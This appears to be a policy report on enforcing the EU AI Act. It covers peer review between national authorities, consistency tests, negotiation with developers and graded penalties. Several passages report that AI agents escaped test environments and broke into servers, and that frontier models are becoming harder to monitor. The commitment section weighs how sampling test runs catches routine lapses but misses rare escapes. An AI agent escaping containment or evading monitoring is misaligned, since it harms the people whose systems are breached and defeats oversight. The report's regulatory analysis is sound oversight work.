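Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, studied whether the list made countries change their laws. She used a statistical model to compare how soon listed and unlisted countries made terrorist financing a crime in the form that the standards require. The comparison needs care because the FATF lists countries that are doing badly, which may differ from the rest in wealth, politics or capacity. Morse found that listing significantly increased the number of countries with such laws. She attributes this to banks, which treat the list as information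 about risk and move business away from listed countries, so that governments face a financial cost even though the FATF imposes none.

Other studies differ on the size of that cost. In an International Monetary Fund working paper covering 89 emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. That is a very large effect for a measure that is legally only a publication. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017) found that blacklisting had no general effect on cross-border bank flows. The studies use different lists, periods and types of capital flow. Listing probably hurts some countries badly and others hardly at all, depending on how much they need foreign banks.

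Morse measured whether a law existed, and the FATF's own figures suggest that countries often pass laws without applying them. The task force reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its Recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, while results on effectiveness remained much worse. Some of the gap may exist only because prosecutions follow laws by several years. But a government facing a deadline will naturally start with a new statute, which reviewers can verify more easily than an honest investigation. Halliday, Levi and Reuter (2014), in *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money*, also criticised the assessments for offering little evidence that compliance reduced crime.

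Listing a country can harm people with no say in the matter. A bank that wants to avoid trouble may close the accounts of charities, small traders or people sending wages home from a listed country, though the FATF tells banks to judge customers by their risk. Poor countries are especially exposed because they have fewer officials to complete an action plan and fewer banks willing to serve them. In October 2024 the FATF partly accepted this criticism and decided to focus on its own members, rich countries and countries with larger financial sectors. It will leave the least developed countries off the list unless they pose a significant risk, and those that do will have two years to improve instead of one.

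A list of negligent AI authorities would also lack the FATF's main source of power, which is that banks avoid countries with weak controls because dirty money can get them into trouble. An AI company has no similar reason to avoid a country with a weak authority, and might prefer one. If the AI Office published a list of the countries without an authority, any pressure would have to come from voters, journalists, members of parliament and other governments. The Greek newspaper report that named six such countries in November 2026 was a small trial of this. The AI Office would be sensible to publish the facts anyway, but it should not expect the effect that Morse found.

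### Why reviewers go easy on one another

Officials who review each other can trade leniency without ever discussing it. A Danish inspector who criticises Austria harshly may later find an Austrian on the team reviewing Denmark. Governments also have other business with each other, and a small country may not want to annoy a neighbour whose vote it needs. Sometimes the reviewers share the fault. If none of the authorities taking part has tested a product this year, none will strongly criticise another for failing to do so.

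Evidence from human rights reviews supports part of this suspicion. Terman and Voeten (2018), in *The Relational Politics of Shaming*, studied the Universal Periodic Review, in which United Nations members question one another about their human rights records. States were more lenient towards their strategic partners, but governments accepted criticism from partners more often than similar criticism from states with weaker ties. A mixed review team is probably better than one that excludes every friendly country, which would remove some favouritism but also some of the people whose advice the authority is most likely to take.

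Random selection alone does not prevent mutual favours. Suppose each of 27 authorities is reviewed by a team of three, drawn at random from the other 26. The chance that Austria will review any given one of its own reviewers is 3 in 26, and the chance that it will review at least one of the three is 1 − (23/26)³, or about 31%. A rule against reviewing your own reviewer in the same cycle reduces that chance to zero and adds almost no work.

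Other design choices help more:

- The reviewers should choose the files, at random from a complete list. An authority that picks its own examples will show its best work.
- They should answer fixed questions before writing general conclusions, such as how many files have had no activity for six months. It is harder to be polite about a number.
- The authority should be able to correct facts and publish its objections, but not to block the report.
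- Someone without a file at stake should lead the team. The EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities have used peer review committees with their own staff in the chair since a reform in 2019, and they follow up the findings after two years.

The drawback of giving the chair to the AI Office is that it competes with national authorities for money and powers, so it could gain from a report that makes them look incompetent. It also now supervises some AI systems directly and will make the same kinds of mistake as they do, so national officials should review its files too. They would learn how the best-staffed supervisor works, and they would find it easier to accept the office's criticism if they could also criticise its work.

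### The case for letting authorities differ

*Learning from Difference* (2008), by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, challenges the assumption that differences are a defect. It describes much EU policy as "experimentalist governance". Governments and EU institutions agree on broad goals and on ways to measure progress. National bodies pursue the goals by whatever methods they think best. In return, they report their results and explain them to peers who tried something else. The participants then revise the goals, measures and methods based on what they learned, and start again. One example is EU water law, which requires "good" water status and leaves much of the method to those who manage the rivers.

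Their argument fits AI rather well, because nobody yet knows the best way to test a hiring tool for bias. If the AI Office imposed one method on all 27 authorities in 2027 and it missed an important fault, every authority would miss the fault and have no different results to alert them. If instead the Dutch authority examines documents, the Finnish one runs thousands of invented applications through the tool and the Spanish one interviews rejected candidates, one of them may find the fault.

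However, differences between countries' methods can harm people. A job applicant in the country with the worst method does not benefit when others learn from her case. A company faces extra costs if it has to satisfy several methods, and a lenient authority can describe its leniency as an experiment. The cycle also depends on honest reporting. Sabel and Zeitlin argue that when parties are unwilling to cooperate, the centre can threaten to impose a solution they would like even less than agreeing one among themselves.

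Authorities should all interpret the law the same way but have some freedom in how they check whether a company has complied. For example, two authorities should agree on whether rejecting all applicants over 50 is a serious incident, because that is a question of what the rule means. They may reasonably use different tests to discover the rejections, provided that someone compares the results and the authorities eventually drop the weaker method. A time limit on trying alternatives, perhaps two years, would keep an experiment from becoming a permanent exemption.

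### Sending every authority the same file

Since no two authorities have the same cases, the central regulator can compare them best by sending all of them an identical file.

Suppose an update causes the application sorter to reject every applicant over 50 at one employer for three weeks. A breach of fundamental-rights law counts as a serious incident, and EU law forbids age discrimination in employment. Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner in more serious cases. One authority may consider the case clearly reportable, while another may answer that a recruiter confirmed each rejection, so the provider has not established that its tool caused the harm.

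Suppose 18 of the 27 authorities call the incident reportable and nine do not. Of the 27 × 26 ÷ 2 = 351 possible pairs of authorities, 18 × 9 = 162 disagree, or 46%. The AI Office then publishes guidance, and in a second test the split is 25 to 2. Now 25 × 2 = 50 pairs disagree, or 14%.

| Reportable | Not reportable | Pairs that disagree | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 13 | 182 | 52% |
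| 18 | 9 | 162 | 46% |
| 25 | 2 | 50 | 14% |
| 27 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The rate at which two authorities disagree is more informative than the size of the majority. If every authority had tossed a coin, two of them would disagree 50% of the time on average. Here the rate is 46%, even with a two-thirds majority, so a company would have learned little about one authority's answer from another's.

The authorities' reasons matter as much as the split. If six of the nine dissenters doubt that the tool caused the rejections and three doubt that the rejections breach fundamental rights, the guidance has to deal mainly with causation. A small panel of lawyers should also write down its own answer before the test, because all twenty-seven authorities could agree and be wrong, and a disagreement rate of zero would not reveal the error. If the panel finds the nine dissenters more convincing, the guidance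 should follow them.

Authorities that receive the same file before and after the guidance may remember the "right" answer without understanding it. The AI Office would do better to prepare two files of similar difficulty, A and B. Half the authorities would get A before the guidance and B afterwards, and the other half the reverse, so that an improvement could not come merely from the second file being easier. Officials will also take more care over a file they know is a test, so the results show how consistent authorities can be, which may be better than how consistent they are in everyday work. Comparing the results with real closed files would give some idea of the gap.

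The same method can detect favouritism. The AI Office could prepare ten files and vary only the company's home country, so that each authority sees a local company in five and a foreign one in the other five. Across 27 authorities, that gives 135 decisions of each kind. If authorities ordered the company to change its product in 70% of the foreign cases and 50% of the local ones, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests, assuming the decisions are independent. But ten decisions would be weak evidence about any single authority, since a difference of one or two files could easily be chance. The test can show that favouritism exists in the EU, but reviewers would then have to read real files to find out which authorities are responsible.

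The test takes less staff time than full reviews. If an official needs a day for each file, each authority would spend two working weeks on ten files. The AI Office could also run the test in 2027, before the reporting duty for high-risk systems starts, and correct its guidance before any real applicant depends on it.

### A precedent from banking

Banking supervisors have used identical cases in this way. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, lets large banks use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans. A bank that reports lower risk can hold less capital to absorb losses. By 2012 investors suspected that some banks were reporting low risk because their models underestimated it, but the banks could answer that their customers were safer.

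To test that answer, the Committee asked 32 large international banks to assess the same hypothetical portfolios of loans to governments, banks and companies, and published the results in July 2013. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but differed over how risky they were. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10%, the differences could move the ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction, so the same loans might produce a ratio of 8% at one bank and 12% at another. For 22 of the banks, the ratio moved by no more than one point.

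The Committee also compared the banks' real portfolios, and found that up to three quarters of the variation in their reported risk came from real differences in their assets. The banks' excuse that their assets differed was therefore mostly true, but the rest of the variation came from differences in banks' and supervisors' practices, and it was large enough to matter. The AI Office could well find the same about countries, with the companies they host explaining most of the difference between their enforcement records.

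In a related exercise, banks calculated the capital required for the same diversified trading portfolio, and their results ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. Part of the variation came from supervisors' choices for individual banks. The Committee evidently concluded that explaining the rules better would not be enough, and in 2017 it limited how far a bank's own models could reduce its capital requirements. For the largest banks, the total had to be at least 72.5% of what a standard formula would give.

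The precedent is imperfect because the Committee tested banks, which had money at stake in their answers, rather than supervisors. It still shows that testing with identical cases can settle an argument that official statistics cannot. It also shows that a regulator needs a remedy ready in case the results are bad. For national authorities, that remedy may eventually be a binding way to settle their disputes.

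### Whether testers get the same result

A regulator can send every authority the same file, but for the most capable AI models the file's contents depend on a test. If two laboratories test the same model and only one finds it dangerous, authorities that rely on different laboratories will reach different decisions even if they interpret the law identically.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which government testing bodies formed in November 2024 and renamed a year later, has tried to deal with this. Its members include the EU, represented by the AI Office. It has run a series of joint testing exercises:

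| Exercise | Models or systems | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, by the US, UK and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented answers about a supplied text, performance in several languages |
| First half of 2025, led by Singapore | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Resistance to harmful requests in ten languages, from French to Kiswahili |
| July 2025, led by Singapore and the UK | AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with software tools | Leaking sensitive information, fraud, cybersecurity |

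The first exercise showed that small differences in method could change the results, although the teams were testing the same model. It is harder to use the later ones to measure disagreement between teams. In the second, national teams worked in different languages, so a difference between the French and Korean results might come from the model, the translation or the people judging the answers. Those exercises were meant to improve testing methods, and they showed that automated judges of a model's answers need human checks. They did not produce a general figure for how far two competent laboratories will differ.

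Two laboratories can test the same agent without making a mistake and still report very different success rates. Suppose the agent breaks into a test server on 20% of its attempts. A laboratory that gives it one attempt will report 20%. A laboratory that gives it five attempts, and counts the task as solved if any of them works, will report 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the developer had promised to stop a launch at 50%, only the second result would stop it.

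Testers therefore need to agree on the number of attempts, the tools the agent may use and the scoring method before they compare results. The AI Office could send one openly available model to several laboratories with a fixed protocol and publish the spread of results. For frontier models, it could have two teams test the same version separately and require them to explain any large difference before it relies on either result. The models in the joint exercises were far less capable than the frontier models of late 2026, which can work on a task for hours. Small differences in set-up have more time to add up on such long tasks.

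## Requesting information and negotiating with AI companies

To judge a frontier model, the AI Office needs test results, security logs and incident records that only the developer holds. Until August 2026, it could see them only if the developer chose to share them. It can now demand them, but it still has good reason to negotiate, because its regulation and compliance team has only 34 people (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), and a few contested cases could keep many of them busy.

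A case that runs its full course has six stages:

1. Officials talk informally with the developer, which may decline to answer.
2. The Commission sends a request for information, a formal demand with a deadline.
3. If the answers fall short, the AI Office evaluates the model or appoints experts to do so.
4. The AI Office opens a structured dialogue, meaning formal talks about what the developer does and what it will change.
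5. The Commission makes the developer's promises binding, or orders measures of its own.
6. Officials check whether the developer keeps its promises, and reopen the case if it does not.

The order of the stages is flexible, and the AI Office may open a structured dialogue before it requests information, before it demands access to a model or before the Commission orders a measure. By early December 2026, no case was publicly known to have gone beyond the second stage.

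### The requests of August 2026

Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, found the AI Office very cooperative during the year of informal compliance talks before its powers began. The information the AI Office got depended on the company. When the Commission wanted access to advanced models, OpenAI approached it, while Anthropic was harder to deal with, according to The Decoder. But Anthropic offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, Agence Europe reported. By 10 September, ENISA was testing newer models from both companies, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

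The two companies also told the Commission about the summer's break-ins by their AI agents before the public heard of them. At the end of July, an official quoted by Euronext was still wondering whether to "follow up more formally".

The Commission did so in August, though sources disagree about the day. Mätzler gives Monday 24 August, and a law firm's note on Mondaq gives Saturday 29 August. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on Wednesday 26 August, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Her account rules out the 29th and is consistent with the 24th, though she named no day.

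The Commission asked some of the leading developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. According to Mondaq, these companies had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. Virkkunen described a wider group, covering developers that had not published the summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

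It is less clear when OpenAI and Anthropic received a formal request. Virkkunen told Euractiv in August that the security questions had not gone to every developer, because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some. On 11 September the Commission had still not said whether the two companies were among the recipients, according to Cornelißen. On 9 October she named both and mentioned several unidentified Chinese companies in Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office made its requests after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Either the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic later than to the others, or it included them in August without confirming it.

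On 9 November Virkkunen said that all the companies had answered the security questions and that officials were analysing the replies, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Three days earlier the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had happened, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

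By early December the Commission had not disclosed how many of the companies questioned about copyright had since published their summaries. That number would be the clearest sign of whether the requests had worked.

### Different procedures for models and AI systems

The AI Office can open a case about a model on its own initiative. Under Article 90, the scientific panel can also send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. After informing the AI Board, the Commission may use its powers in response.

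Under Article 91 the Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any further information it needs to judge compliance. Each request must include its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the possible fines. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request on its behalf.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the developer's information is insufficient to show whether it complies, or to investigate a frontier model's systemic risks. The second ground does not require any suspicion of a breach, so the AI Office could evaluate leading models routinely. It must consult the AI Board before any evaluation. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 covers the technical means of access and the choice of independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation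 also lets a developer that faces a fine see the file and respond in writing to the preliminary findings.

Under Article 93, the Commission can order a developer to meet its documentation or copyright duties without evaluating its model, but it can order the developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". If the AI Office never evaluates models, it therefore gives up one of its main means of pressure. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk during a structured dialogue, the Commission may make the offer binding and close the case.

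For the AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence, Articles 75a and 75b set out a separate procedure.

| | Models (Articles 90 to 93) | AI systems (Articles 75a and 75b) |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company answer? | Yes | Only if the Commission makes the request by formal decision |
| Answers that can bring a fine | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading ones | Incorrect or misleading ones; after a decision, incomplete ones too |
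| Technical access | Through an interface, or to source code | Access orders |
| Visits | No right to enter premises | Inspections, remote or on site, with interviews |
| Binding commitments | Only on reducing systemic risks | On the AI system concerned |

The Commission can send a company a "simple" request for information about an AI system without adopting a formal decision, but the company may ignore it. Simple requests are quick because they involve no decision that the company could challenge in court. However, a company with something to hide does best to stay silent, since it can be fined for a misleading answer but not for failing to reply. The AI Office could remove this advantage by following every unanswered simple request with a formal decision on a date announced in advance.

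Mätzler noticed that the August letters to model developers were also titled "Simple request for information". This is confusing, because Article 91 has no voluntary version and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request. Euractiv nevertheless says the Commission repeats an unanswered request before considering a fine. The Commission may choose to proceed this way, but a developer that counts on a second letter risks being fined without one.

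In the August cases, a developer could settle the security questions by committing to better protection against systemic risks. Companies in the copyright cases cannot settle this way, because a missing training-data summary is not a systemic risk. They have to publish the summary or face an order or a fine.

### What gives a small regulator bargaining power

A developer has less reason to offer anything if it expects the AI Office to do no more than ask questions. In a hypothetical case, outside tests and repairs would cost the developer €5 million, and a temporary restriction on selling its model in the EU would cost it €100 million. It should agree to the tests and repairs if it thinks refusing would bring more than a 5% chance of the restriction. If it believes the AI Office lacks the staff to complete an evaluation, it will put that chance close to zero and probably refuse.

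A regulator that can carry out only a few evaluations can still use the threat of one to get fuller answers from many companies. Suppose it supervises 15 frontier developers and can evaluate three a year. If it chooses at random, each developer faces a 20% chance of evaluation, however well it answers the regulator's questions. If it announces that it will evaluate the three whose answers leave the most unexplained, each developer can lower its own chance by answering more fully than the others. The method fails if all 15 agree to say little, but rivals would find such an agreement hard to keep.

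Information from elsewhere also strengthens the AI Office's position. The European Commission has opened three channels and promises to keep what it receives confidential:

- People who work with developers can report violations through a whistleblower tool.
- Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain about its developer. Article 89(2) gives them this right, and Mondaq notes that a well-supported complaint can lead to a request for information.
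- Anyone can use a complaint tool, but only against providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises.

If an escaped AI agent breaks into a hospital supplier's server, the supplier may have the best evidence of what happened. Unless the supplier builds on the same developer's model, neither it nor the hospital's patients have a dedicated channel for complaining about the model. They can still write to the AI Office, and a form for incident victims would cost very little.

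The AI Office can use outside reports to check a developer's answers. Suppose a developer lists 20 incidents, and the AI Office has independently learned of ten from victims and whistleblowers. If eight of those ten are on the developer's list, the two missing ones show that the answer was incomplete, and the overlap suggests that the list covers about 80% of all incidents. The total would then be about 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25, and probably higher, because large incidents are more likely to appear on both lists and small ones may appear on neither. This would give the Commission at least a rough version of the overall picture it lacked in November. The method works best if the AI Office asks for the full list before it reveals what it knows.

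Equal treatment makes companies more willing to agree. A developer that delays a launch by a month for outside tests may lose customers to a rival that does not. If both accept the same delay, neither gains an advantage. The AI Office should therefore send the same core questions to every developer of a systemic-risk model, on the same day and with the same deadline, and vary only the follow-up questions.

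The August security requests seem to have departed from this. According to Virkkunen, some developers received formal questions, while others did not because they were already talking to officials. The companies in talks may well have disclosed more. But informal requests don't carry a warning about fines, so those companies face less legal risk than the ones that received the formal letter.

### Writing a commitment that officials can check

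Suppose a developer's agents have escaped from a test environment, and the developer wants to settle. It might offer this:

> We will strengthen the isolation of our test environments and work with external experts where appropriate.

The developer could keep this promise by adding one filter and holding one meeting. Officials would have no way to show that it had broken its word. A better version, with invented details, would be:

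> From 1 March 2027 we will run agents equipped with hacking tools only on networks not connected to the public internet. We will log every attempted outside connection and keep the logs for two years. Every three months, a tester chosen by the AI Office will inspect 300 test runs picked at random from all our runs, and will send the findings to the AI Office and to us on the same day. We will report any successful connection within two days. These duties end on 1 March 2029.

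This version covers every agent with hacking tools, not just one named model, so it still applies when the developer replaces a model. The AI Office chooses the tester, so the developer cannot pick a lenient one. The Office also receives the findings before anyone can soften them.

The sample size is 300 because, if 1% of runs involved a forbidden connection, a random sample of that size would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. If only one run in a thousand did, the chance would fall to about 26%. Sampling is therefore good at detecting routine carelessness but poor at detecting rare escapes, so the commitment also requires logs and immediate reports. The tester must also confirm that the list of runs is complete, for instance by comparing it with records of computing use.

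A commitment can also bypass a legal dispute. Constantin reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers agents that escape during testing. A developer can promise safer tests without conceding that it broke the law, and the Commission gets its safeguards without waiting years for a judgment. But the legal question stays open, so a rival that refuses to make any commitment can still use its best argument, that the Act doesn't cover these agents.

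Closing a case is risky if it is unclear when it can be reopened. Article 93(3) lets the Commission declare that it has no further grounds for action, but lists no reasons for reversing that declaration. Under EU competition law, the Commission may reopen a case if the facts change materially, if the company breaks its commitments, or if the company provided incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The AI Office would be wise to write the same three reasons into every decision. Article 101 also does not list broken commitments separately as finable conduct. The Commission would probably argue that a binding commitment counts as a measure under Article 93, but it would be safer to state this in the decision.

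Microsoft's commitment on web browsers shows why a regulator needs to check that companies keep their promises. In 2009 Microsoft committed to offering Windows users in Europe a choice of browser for five years, and the European Commission made the commitment legally binding. The promise was precise, and anyone with a new computer could see whether Microsoft kept it. Yet from May 2011 to July 2012 about 15 million users did not get the choice, and in December 2011 Microsoft reported to the Commission that it was complying. The Commission fined it €561 million in 2013. Officials missed this for over a year even though the evidence was on ordinary people's screens, so they would very probably miss a change inside an AI laboratory.

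### How negotiations go wrong

Talks can last so long that their outcome no longer matters, because a frontier model may be replaced before the regulator has finished asking about it. The Act sets no time limit on a structured dialogue, and a developer that keeps supplying documents looks cooperative while it continues to sell the model. OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission by 31 July. On 6 November, 14 weeks later, the AI Office was still asking them how many incidents there had been. Part of this delay is understandable, since the companies may not know the number either.

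A published timetable would help. The AI Office could allow 20 working days for answers and ten for follow-up questions, then give itself 30 more to close the case, open a structured dialogue or start an evaluation. The whole process would take 12 weeks, so for requests sent on 24 August it would have ended on 16 November. A hard case may need longer, but the AI Office should then have to explain the delay to the AI Board.

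Confidential settlements may also give one developer easier terms than another without anyone outside knowing. The Commission did not publish a list of the August recipients. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how a company protects its model would help thieves, but the duties themselves are rarely so sensitive. The public can know that a developer must undergo an outside test every three months without knowing which weaknesses the tester found. If two developers of similar models receive different terms, the decision should explain why, or each new company will ask for the easiest terms it has heard rumours of.

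The most serious weakness is reliance on what developers report about themselves. In a November open letter to EU leaders, described by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. These organisations want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results. Hungary has proposed putting outside evaluators inside the laboratories that build advanced models, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

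Evaluators working in a company's laboratory could see failed tests that never appear in a report, but they may come to depend on the company's staff for access and explanations. The AI Office should therefore rotate them and pay them itself. It could also repeat a few of the developer's tests independently. If both teams use the same set-up, and the developer reports that its model fails a dangerous task 95% of the time while the AI Office's experts find that it fails 60% of the time, officials have a reason to doubt the developer's other results.

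### How soon to use the powers

Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and to Virkkunen, asking them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the AI Office to focus on the few developers with the most capable models, and not to wait for a major incident in areas such as biological risk. The November letter went further, asking the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and withdrawals.

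A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers. There is a reasonable case for this. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about incidents before the public knew, and they might share less if every disclosure led to a sanction. ENISA was able to test their models without any announced use of the evaluation power. The AI Office is also short of staff. The most prominent cases raise an untested legal question, and an early defeat in court could weaken the office for years. Sanctions also risk political retaliation. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, Donald Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price".

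However, this friendly approach had limited results. After a year of informal talks, more than 30 companies had still not published a training-data summary or had not answered questions about copyright. The AI Office found the voluntary disclosures about the summer's incidents insufficient. Even the compulsory incident reports disappointed the Commission. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier, quoted by Cornelißen, reminded developers in September that a report is "not just a tick-box". He would not disclose when OpenAI had filed its report.

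By contrast, every recipient had answered the formal security questions within 11 weeks. This is only modest evidence that compulsion works, because the quality of the answers is unknown and the companies were under intense public scrutiny at the time. It still favours making requests compulsory from the start, which places little burden on a cooperative developer.

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks without accusing the developer of anything. Critics and defenders of the Commission both tend to treat an evaluation as an escalation, which makes their disagreement sharper than it needs to be. In the first half of 2027, the AI Office could evaluate one model from each of two or three leading developers, using a published rule to choose them. Officials would gain practice, and developers would learn that the office will use its powers before any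 dispute over a fine. The Commission could reasonably wait longer before fining a developer, especially where the obligation was unclear, as long as it tells the company in writing what has to change and by when.

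## Raising penalties on AI companies step by step

A developer that receives a formal question from the AI Office will consider what happens if it answers badly. If the only possible penalty is a ban on its model, it can assume that officials will hardly ever impose one. Graded penalties are ones the regulator can use in ordinary cases. They start mild, increase if the breach continues, and ease once the company has fixed it.

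### Why start mild

The best-known account of this method is *Responsive Regulation* (1992) by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, which describes enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator does most of its work at the base, where it persuades companies to comply. If a company ignores persuasion, the regulator moves up to warning letters, then civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and finally permanent loss of the licence. The regulator moves back down when the company corrects its breach.

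Some companies break rules by mistake and others because it is profitable, and a regulator can't easily tell them apart at first. Punishing everyone from the start makes well-meaning companies defensive and less willing to share information, while relying only on persuasion lets cynical companies take advantage. If the regulator starts with persuasion and then raises penalties step by step, it can learn from each company's behaviour which kind it is dealing with.

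Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that persuasion works better when the regulator has a severe sanction in reserve. But a regulator with only a severe sanction is weak, because it can rarely justify using it. Withdrawing a frontier model from the European market, for example, would also hurt every European business that had built a product on the model.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom studied farmers, herders and villagers who had shared water, pasture or forest for generations without ruining it. She found that graduated sanctions were one feature the lasting arrangements had in common. In some Japanese villages, someone caught breaking the rules of the common forest might have to give the guard sake, while the worst offenders risked banishment. A light first penalty allows for honest mistakes and bad years, and still shows everyone that the guards are watching. AI regulators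 can't rely on neighbours to notice violations as these villages could, because people outside a company will not see it skip a safety test.

Escalation also requires the regulator to know about earlier breaches, which is difficult when 27 countries enforce the same law. If every authority starts with a warning, the maker of the application sorter could receive 27 first warnings for the same fault. Article 99(11) requires governments to report their fines to the Commission once a year, but not their warnings. The AI Office could keep a shared register of fines and warnings, so that the second authority to find a fault treats it as a second breach.

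The Commission already punishes repeat offenders more heavily in competition cases. Its 2006 guidelines on fines let it raise the basic amount by up to 100% for each earlier infringement of the same or a similar kind. A regulator can also supervise repeat offenders more heavily. Winston Harrington showed in a 1988 model that a regulator with capped fines can get more compliance by inspecting recent offenders more often, and relaxing only after they pass. Companies then comply to avoid the extra inspections as well as the fine. If a developer misled the AI Office, the office could commit to evaluating each of that developer's new models for the next two years.

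### What tests of the method have found

The evidence is mixed, and none of it comes from AI. The strongest result is from Shimshack and Ward (2005), a study of water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. It found that one additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of this drop came from the regulator's reputation, as other mills saw the fine and took more care. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect on compliance. The lower steps of the pyramid may therefore achieve little unless companies can see that fines sometimes follow.

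Makkai and Braithwaite (1994) found support for the gentler half of the theory in Australian nursing homes. Homes did better at their next inspection if inspectors had disapproved of their failings but treated staff with respect, and worse if inspectors had stigmatised them. However, the study tested only how inspectors behaved, not the whole pyramid. Nielsen and Parker (2009) surveyed large Australian businesses about the national competition regulator and found only limited evidence that the regulator escalated as the theory prescribes or that escalating changed what companies did.

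Mascini and Van Wijk (2009) found that Dutch food inspectors disagreed about how to treat violations, and that companies often experienced their approach as more coercive than the inspectors had intended. This study is the most worrying for anyone who wants uniform compliance, because if inspectors within one agency differ this much, 27 agencies told to "escalate where appropriate" will differ more.

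There is fairly good evidence that visible fines deter, some evidence that respectful treatment helps, and much weaker evidence for the full sequence of steps. Perhaps 15 frontier developers watch each other closely, so the reputation effect could be as strong among them as it was among the mills, but nobody has measured it.

### When one breach is too many

Graded penalties suit breaches that are frequent and small. If a developer files an incident report three days late, the regulator risks little by warning it and waiting to see whether it does so again. But if the developer releases a model that gives real help with a biological weapon, the regulator may not get a chance to escalate. It may also find out too late to reverse the release. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), people can copy them anywhere, and a recall will not retrieve the copies.

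Baldwin and Black (2008) make this objection in general terms in *Really Responsive Regulation*, writing that a regulator may have to go straight to the upper levels when a risk is potentially catastrophic. A fine also deters poorly when the harm is far larger than the company could pay, because the company risks only what it owns.

The objection limits where graded penalties should be used, but they still work well for the smaller lapses that often precede large accidents, such as missing logs, rushed tests or unreported near misses. The regulator can start with low penalties when a company breaches its duties to report and document, but should start with a restriction when a dangerous model is about to reach the market.

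The European Commission may order interim measures before it opens proceedings, which can include keeping a model off the market. Article 5(3) of its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that a breach appears likely at first sight.

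The legal basis for this power may be weak. The AI Act's articles on models do not mention interim measures, and the regulation rests on two provisions that let the Commission set out procedures for evaluations and fines. A developer could argue that stopping a launch is more than procedure, and that the Act doesn't apply before a model reaches the market, a point already disputed for escaped AI agents. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim measure among the grounds for a fine. For a model already on the market, the Commission would have a stronger legal basis in Article 93, which expressly covers restriction, withdrawal and recall.

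### The AI Act's penalties in order

For a company that develops a general-purpose model, the sanctions run roughly as follows, from the mildest to the most severe:

1. a fine for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer
2. a fine for breaching one of the Act's duties, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher
3. an order to comply or to reduce a systemic risk, with a further fine for ignoring it
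4. a restriction on selling the model
5. withdrawal, which stops further supply, or recall, which also removes the model from those who already have it

The steps below these are informal and correspond to the base of the pyramid. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, reports that the AI Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first tool and expects them to continue, perhaps more intensively, now that it can impose fines.

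The Act does not oblige the Commission to take the steps in order, and their costs overlap, since an order to add a safety filter may cost a developer less than a large fine. In Osborne Clarke's copy of Article 93, the clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall does not require an evaluation that raises concerns first, although the clause on the milder order to reduce a risk does. A court would still ask whether such a drastic measure was proportionate, and the Commission would struggle to show that it was without an evaluation.

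The levels of the fines depend on who is enforcing and against what.

| | National authority, AI systems (Article 99) | AI Office, AI systems (Article 75c) | Commission, models (Article 101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned AI practice | €35 million or 7% of turnover | The same | Not applicable |
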